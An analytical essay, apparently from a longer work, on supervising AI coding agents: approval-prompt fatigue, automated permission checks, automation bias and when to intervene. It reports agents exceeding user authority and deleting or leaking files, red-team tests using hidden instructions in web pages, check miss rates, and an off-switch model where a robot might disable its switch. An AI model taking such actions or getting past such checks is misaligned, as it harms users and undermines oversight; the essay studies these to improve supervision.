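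Turan labelled 125 actions by hand and chose many that were hard to judge. He counted 83 of them as dangerous, meaning that the agent should either get approval first or not do them at all. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then begins to tire. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

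Each review beyond the capacity lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% after 40 more.

| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

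A guard that sends the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones through itself, but sending too many tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. In this model, sending an extra action never makes that action riskier, because even an exhausted reviewer is more likely to stop a dangerous action than a guard that would let it through. It does make later actions riskier, because the reviewer is more tired when they arrive.

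Whether an extra review is worthwhile depends on how likely the action is to be dangerous. Suppose the reviewer has begun to tire and now catches 80% of dangerous actions, and ten more dangerous actions will arrive before the catch rate reaches its minimum. One extra review lowers the chance of catching each of the ten by two percentage points, so the reviewer misses 0.2 more of them on average. The extra review itself adds an average of 0.8 catches if the action is dangerous and none if it is safe. The action is therefore worth sending for review only if it has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous.

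Turan makes clear that he assumed the tiring curve and did not measure it in people. His result that reviewing everything is worse follows largely from that assumption. If reviewers stayed equally careful throughout, sending them everything would catch the most. Some of his other choices make his reviewer better than a real one, since real people make mistakes even when they are fresh. But his reviewer also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's volunteers were back to normal after a half-hour break. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three different reviewers, the three agreed only moderately.

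A company therefore cannot use the percentages to decide how many actions to send for review. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Even the best threshold in the table lets at least 22% of the dangerous actions through, so a better threshold is not enough. A second reviewer would help more. If two people with a capacity of 25 split the reviews evenly, neither begins to tire until they have done 50 between them, and each then tires half as fast per action the guard sends as a lone reviewer would. They would do at least as well as one reviewer with a capacity of 50, so the share of dangerous actions that get through would fall from 42% to 22% or less. Experiments on repeated approval prompts are needed to show whether real reviewers tire after 25 prompts, 250 or not at all, and some have begun to measure the decline.

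## What happens to approval prompts when they repeat

An approval prompt stops the work until somebody answers it, and the easiest way to restart the work is to say yes. A nurse can let an alarm ring while finishing with another patient, but a developer whose coding agent asks to run a command may get nothing more from the agent until they reply.

"Yes" is also nearly always the right answer. An alarm sounds because a detector has found something, but many agents ask for approval before every action of a broad type, such as running any command. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous. A supervisor who approves every command without reading the prompt is right 99.9% of the time. One who reads each prompt for ten seconds spends almost three hours reading for every dangerous command, still has to recognise it, and on most days finds none.

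Doctors and web users were answering prompts like these long before coding agents existed, and researchers have recorded millions of their answers.

### Drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another of the patient's drugs. The doctor can accept or override the warning. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. To find out whether the cause was too much work or too much repetition, they analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received 326,203 drug alerts and almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due.

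In one study, clinicians who saw more patients accepted about as many reminders as the others. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats (the same reminder for the same patient within a year) was associated with a 10% lower rate. A clinician who gets four reminders a visit would therefore accept slightly fewer in total than one who gets three, in a ratio of 2.8 (4 × 0.7) to 3. Perhaps clinicians have time for only so many extra tasks per visit, however many the system suggests. The study was observational, though, and did not measure time pressure.

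Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for acceptance to decline. After overriding an alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. These overrides were not necessarily careless, because a doctor who has already decided that two drugs are safe together for a patient learns nothing from a second warning. Nobody checked which overrides were correct, so the records do not show how many were mistakes.

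Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak and then a drop, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. This is weak evidence against habituation, because the typical clinician was getting more than 4,000 reminders a year and may already have been used to reminders in general. The researchers also cite a trial in which responses to a new type of alert about recruiting patients for a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

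Timing may also matter. Most of these reminders appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record to do something else.

### Browser warnings

When a web browser flags a site as possibly dangerous, it shows a warning and blocks the page until the user leaves or clicks through. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million of these warnings.

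| Reason for the warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People do not always click "yes" just to get on with what they were doing. Nearly all warnings of the first two kinds were true, and most users heeded them. Identity warnings often came from nothing worse than a badly configured website, and users clicked through them much more often, as discounting would predict.

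One reason the browsers' click-through rates differed on identity warnings is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one suspicious site when warned but visits another nine times. This person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), despite making the same two decisions. Chrome users may also have paid less attention because they saw more warnings, but the click-through rate alone is not enough to tell.

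Vance and colleagues (2018) provide more direct evidence of habituation. They used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to study how people respond to security warnings over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that repeated exposure reduces attention.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an AI model automatically reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with the largest experiment so far on approval prompts for agents.

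A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

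Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full comparison follows.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed. A safety assessment that multiplies the two miss rates, as if the person and the check failed independently, would therefore overestimate how many commands they would stop together.

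Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Turan had to assume this decline in his simulation, but his reviewer caught everything when fresh, while these testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Fatigue cannot explain those early failures. The testers may not have read the prompts or understood the commands, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

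The decline could have more than one cause. Each tester was given only one planted command, which kept them from learning to look for others. As a result, the early and late results come from different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was randomized. If the fastest clickers got through the most prompts, the late group would contain more careless people from the start.

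### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting raises larger doubts, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Developers would probably be more careful with their own projects, but if the difference were as large as in the bank study, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

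The testers may also have done better than ordinary users would because they knew someone was evaluating them, the planted command was clearly dangerous, and a real user may go weeks without seeing such a command.

The experiment also leaves out how many harmless commands each side would have stopped, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was assessing its own product, which is more useful to customers if it stops less often. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that the check does better than people who constantly approve actions, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

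None of these objections seems enough to account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89% for plainly dangerous commands. They give stronger reason to doubt that either figure would hold in real work.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is harder to interpret because users choose their mode. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure so that he can verify each action himself. If others do the same,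 manual sessions will contain more serious harm partly because they contain more dangerous work.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure doesn't show that many users click through by reflex, as Anthropic infers, though they may. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and the user wants all the others, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, which is more than real users do, and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. The approval rate barely distinguishes the best reviewer from the worst because it depends almost entirely on the harmless commands. The tester study is better evidence, despite its artificial setting, because responses to planted commands do distinguish good reviewers from bad ones.

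Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting a task, so the same people can say no to the same agent. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code in the middle of other work because it comes once per task, in ordinary language, when the user is already thinking about what they want.

But the 39% does not show that reviewing plans catches danger. A user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or uses the wrong software library, and an agent following a safe plan can still run a dangerous command that the plan never mentioned. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to plant the same hazards in plans and in individual prompts.

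### What developers do with the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several descriptions of how they handle requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found the requests so similar that "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

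About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they did not expect. Focusing on these requests is sensible if the prompt shows what the action will do. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers is probably below 48%.

Many users switch the prompts off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information for a sound decision (a few reports fell into both groups). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but its effect depends on what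 the script contains.

Public reports cannot show how risky it is to turn prompts off, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. They do show that an assessment of approval prompts has to include the time when prompts are off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and users in the other three-quarters refused them at the same rate as the testers, users would stop only about 10% of them. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

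### Asking less often

Designers can instead limit prompts to actions that could do lasting harm, so that a larger share of them should be refused. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that works this way. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, asks the user only about access to sensitive files, and lets the user review all changes at the end, before any become permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still held for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts and interrupted the user less.

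Permission prompts are still necessary for secrets, since nobody can undo the leak of a password. For everything else, the design lets the user make one decision about the results, which are easier to understand, instead of many decisions about commands. But a user who approves commands without reading them could do the same with the final changes, and a test of how agents behave cannot show whether users would.

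Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested ways to show people fewer prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked about the rest. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

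| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 40% | 60% | 142 s |
| An AI model, then the person | 10 | 46% | 54% | 120 s |
| Standing rules, then the person | 10.9 | 67% | 40% | 129 s |

Fewer prompts did not make participants more careful. The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to them, so they should have refused 70% of its prompts, but they still approved almost half of the unrequested actions. An automated check that only refers actions to a person can stop an action only if that person refuses it. However, the whole study took participants about 11 minutes, so they may never have become tired enough for fewer prompts to help.

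The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

It is less clear why this group approved so much more when asked. People who chose "never" did not see the prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with, but this cannot explain the whole difference. For spending, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 19 of them approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused, 54% of the 35 would have approved it, compared with 32% of the group that decided every action. Setting the rules may have left people feeling they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. He also recruited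 part of this group later, without random assignment.

"Never" rules did work, blocking 31 actions without needing anyone's attention. Standing permissions are therefore most promising as firm limits on things the user is sure about. Many practitioners already have such limits in mind. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full control of the system.

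In Yan's study, the group that decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The actions in Yan's study were milder, so danger does not explain the higher rate. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and named the money, data or recipient involved. "No" was also the right answer 7 times in 18, which gave participants a reason to keep reading the prompts. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these two features mattered more, but designers can change both.

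### Letting software approve instead

Boredom doesn't affect an automated check, and in Anthropic's study its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The check could also make the remaining prompts more worthwhile. According to Anthropic's figures for ordinary use, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), it misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an agent takes 10,000 actions.

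1. Ten actions are dangerous. The check stops about eight and misses about two.
2. Of the 9,990 harmless actions, it wrongly stops about 40.
3. A person who reviewed only the stopped actions would see about 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and one in six would be a real danger.

Someone might review these prompts carefully, but that won't reveal the two dangerous actions that the check missed, because those actions never reach the reviewer.

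The share of dangerous actions that auto mode's check misses depends heavily on the kind of danger. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the instructions leave open which systems the agent may touch or how much risk it may take. The check missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Among the actions it examined, it missed 70% of those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly stopped 32% of the permitted ones. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so the results do not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. The results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

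A person might do better in these cases, because users know what they meant. Two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed said they were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. But AmPermBench included no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would have caught more.

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack the check. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples used to make it.

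A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in material such as web pages could trick the agent into harmful actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the check works, because the same models without any checks fell for only 0.09% of attacks. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved this problem.

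Users are already moving from approving actions to relying on the check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan for terminal and VS Code sessions. Anthropic reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Between interruptions, a user who wants to stop the agent has to notice the problem unprompted.

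For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Given how its testers performed, this advice is safe only if people review a few important actions much better than a stream of routine ones. That is plausible because they would know why they were being asked, but the tester study did not measure it. Until someone does, it would be sensible to keep the automated check running during manual review and make sure a mistaken approval can be undone.

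## Stepping in too rarely and too often

Users who let an automated check approve an agent's actions still have to decide when to interrupt the agent. Those who stop it whenever something looks odd catch more mistakes but waste more work, so an assessor has to count both missed mistakes and unnecessary interruptions.

| | The system would have caused harm | The system would have done no harm |
|---|---|---|
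| Supervisor steps in | Harm prevented, if the intervention works | Over-intervention: work delayed or made worse |
| Supervisor leaves it alone | Under-intervention: the harm happens | The system finishes its work |

### When stepping in is worth it

Supervisors rarely know which column they are in. Suppose a supervisor thinks the system will cause harm with probability *p*. Let *N* be the cost of a needless intervention and *M* the cost of a missed one. Stepping in is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*N*. Leaving the system alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Stepping in is therefore better when

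*pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*, or *p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

If missing a needed intervention is 50 times as bad as making a needless one, the threshold for stepping in is a 1/51 chance of harm, or about 2%. A supervisor who sees a 3% chance of harm should step in, even though 97 out of 100 such interventions will be needless.

The threshold is higher when stepping in is itself dangerous. A driver who brakes to a halt on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash. If braking needlessly is a fifth as bad as missing a real hazard, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The threshold also rises if interventions often fail. If missing a hazard is 50 times as bad as intervening needlessly, and intervening prevents the harm only half the time, the threshold is 1/26, or about 4%. The threshold falls when intervening is less disruptive, so a button that pauses an agent without losing its work justifies stopping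 the agent on weaker suspicions.

Designers make the same trade-off in software, as Uber did when it programmed the delay before emergency braking into its Tempe car.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, makes supervisors step in too rarely. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a 1999 experiment with 80 students, summarised in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

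Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, states that the aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events and a wrong prompt for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, although the correct reading was on the screen. Both errors count as under-intervention here because the student let the aid's mistake stand.

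The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If a mistake on one of the 12 does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88, the students were better off without the aid.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain these results. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had stopped looking.

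In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every prompt. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the wrong prompts students followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

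Professional pilots made a similar mistake in a simulator study that Aviation Today describes. Almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

AI aids have produced the same kind of error. Wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Automation bias may also explain some of the approvals in Anthropic's planted-command study.

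### Forecasters who adjust too much

Someone who looks hard for a machine's mistakes may also see mistakes that aren't there. Business forecasting is a good place to study this because a company can compare both the software's original forecast and the human's revised one with actual sales to see whether the change helped.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies based in Britain. On average, the companies' forecasters adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts. In the three non-retail companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points.

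That small gain was the net result of good and bad changes. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because people make them only when they have definite information that the software lacks, such as a coming promotion. Small ones mostly wasted time. Downward adjustments helped more than upward ones, over a third of which moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, attribute this pattern to optimism. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6.

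The fourth company, a retailer, seemed to do far worse. Its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often trying to estimate how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, because they wanted to avoid running out. By the same cost rule, a shop should keep adding stock until the chance of running out falls to *N*/(*N* + *M*), where *N* is the cost of an unsold item and *M* the cost of a lost sale. If a lost sale costs much more than an unsold item, most of the extra stock will go unsold, and a sensible policy will look like bad judgement when it is judged on accuracy. The retailer's policy may still have been wrong, because its forecasters had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable.

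### Judges who override risk scores

Overrides are harder to score when the decision prevents one of the outcomes from being observed. If a bail judge releases a defendant before trial whom an algorithm recommended detaining, the court later learns whether that person missed a hearing or was arrested again. But if the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns what that person would have done.

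Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city. The court assigned cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would detain, and how those people behave indicates what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released. The researchers extrapolated from this to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had decided alone.

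They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge may release fewer people simply because he or she dislikes risk more, which is a choice of threshold, like the criterion in signal detection theory. With the release rate fixed, the comparison measures only how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones.

The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, and on average this increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ten percent of the judges beat the algorithm. The rest did worse, and nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

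The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the court could not have identified the better ones by counting overrides. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

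Judges may also be weighing the consequences for themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient one raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge, who can point to it if the defendant reoffends. An employer who punishes only missed failures, or only needless stops, can likewise expect supervisors to shift their thresholds for stepping in.

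### Screeners who caught faulty scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of the judges. The staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a technical fault gave the software wrong information about some families, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

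Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases, which suggests that staff had recognised real need.

Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The highest-risk cases were flagged, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a flag. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they went along with mistaken flags less often, but still more than half the time.

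De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff could hear the details of the call and look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned the job before the score existed. People hired later might depend on the score more. The fault was also often mild. The study could not separate these influences experimentally.

The students in Skitka's experiment also had accurate information, but they were busy with the joystick, and checking the gauges was an extra task. The hotline staff and the judges were there to examine cases. The judges' algorithm was working as intended, however, so to improve on it they had to predict human behaviour better than it did. The hotline staff only had to notice that a score didn't fit the family's history. People may therefore be better at catching a system that has broken down than at improving one that works, though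 three such different studies cannot establish this.

### Replaying what the car would have done

When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, the car never gets the chance to make the mistake. Waymo estimates what would have happened by simulating the next few seconds. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method:

1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover into a simulator. They run the software version that was on the car that day, because a newer one might already have learned from the event.
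2. They check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it does, they also simulate the other person's response. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the safety driver kept going. The recording shows the car behind maintaining its speed, which in the simulation would cause a crash. In reality its driver would probably have braked, so a model of human reactions replaces the recording.
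4. If the vehicles still touch, the engineers estimate how badly someone might have been hurt.

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers. Simulations predicted that in 29 cases the car would have been in a collision if the safety driver had not taken over. In 27 of these the driver avoided the collision, and in the other two the real collision was milder than the simulated one. None of the simulated collisions was likely to cause severe injuries, though five would probably have set off an airbag.

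More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so there must have been over 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles or so. Only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons. Schwall and colleagues don't report how many, so nobody can calculate from their figures what share of the safety takeovers were needless.

The method can also misjudge close calls, because its model of human reactions gives one fixed response to each situation. Suppose 1,000 takeovers each prevented a 3% chance of a collision, because one driver in 33 would have been too distracted to brake. If a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless takeover, all of them were justified, and together they prevented about 30 collisions. A simulation in which the other driver always brakes in time would count all 1,000 as needless. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes instead,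 which would fix this if the probabilities were realistic.

Waymo built and ran these simulations using its own models of human behaviour, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. The simulations also leave out any collision that might follow the first. The safety drivers were selected for good driving records, trained for the job and monitored for drowsiness, so their takeovers are a poor guide to what a car owner would do.

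In later work, Waymo reconstructed crashes and replaced the human drivers with its software. When the software replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, 8% of the simulations ended much like the original crash. In all of these, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The reconstructions relied on police reports, which contain far less detail than a car's own sensor recordings. Replay is most convincing when it starts from a complete record and covers only a few seconds.

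### Interrupting AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most data on how people supervise AI agents. It measures how long Claude Code works in each turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, and then became somewhat shorter.

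Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but the figures also have other explanations. New users mostly approved actions one at a time, so they could stop the agent by refusing a prompt, which the interruption rate doesn't count. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who give up after ten.

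Most interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections in 32%, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users either had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the sessions to check its classifications.

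The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted. In about a third of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. These questions reduce how much the user has to watch, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, not when it confidently misunderstands its instructions.

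A high interruption rate could come from careful supervision or from restlessness. The table compares four hypothetical users who each supervise 1,000 turns, 20 of which would cause harm if nobody stepped in. Each needless interruption adds 1 penalty point, and each missed failure adds 50.

| User | Turns interrupted | Failures stopped | Needless interruptions | Failures missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
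| Watches closely | 9% | 18 | 72 | 2 | 172 |
| Interrupts at random | 9% | 2 | 88 | 18 | 988 |
| Interrupts less, but selectively | 5% | 15 | 35 | 5 | 285 |
| Never interrupts | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

The first two users interrupt equally often, but one does almost six times as much damage as the other. The third interrupts less often than the second and does far better. The user who interrupts at random does hardly better than the one who never looks.

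The intervention rate also depends on the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help, but the same drop could also have occurred if they had stopped paying attention.

Replay could help separate these explanations. A company could restore a copy of a project to the moment of an interruption, let the agent continue in isolation and see whether it does any harm. Agents don't always act the same way, so repeating this 100 times would give an estimate of the probability of harm to compare with the threshold. Replay would work well for files and test databases, but less well when the agent's next step depends on how a customer answers an email. Failures the user missed would be in uninterrupted turns,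 so the company would also have to check a random sample of those.

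## Estimating and testing what a supervisor will do

Replaying a past interruption can show whether the supervisor needed to step in. Before letting an agent run, an organisation also has to predict what share of future failures its supervisors will stop. It can't infer that share from the supervisors' ability to stop the agent. Mathematical models of AI systems that accept being stopped don't provide it either, because most assume a person who responds well.

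### What the formal models take for granted

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its own off switch working. The robot wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. The game has one round, and waiting costs nothing. The robot's gain from waiting is

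Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the value of the action to the human, π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows it, and switching off is worth 0. If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 9, so Δ, the gain from waiting, is 5. Now suppose the human allows all the good actions but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Waiting is then worth 4.68, and Δ falls to 0.68. The robot should still ask, but only if the burden of asking is less than 0.68. If this human also refused 8% of the good actions, acting at once would be slightly better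 than asking.

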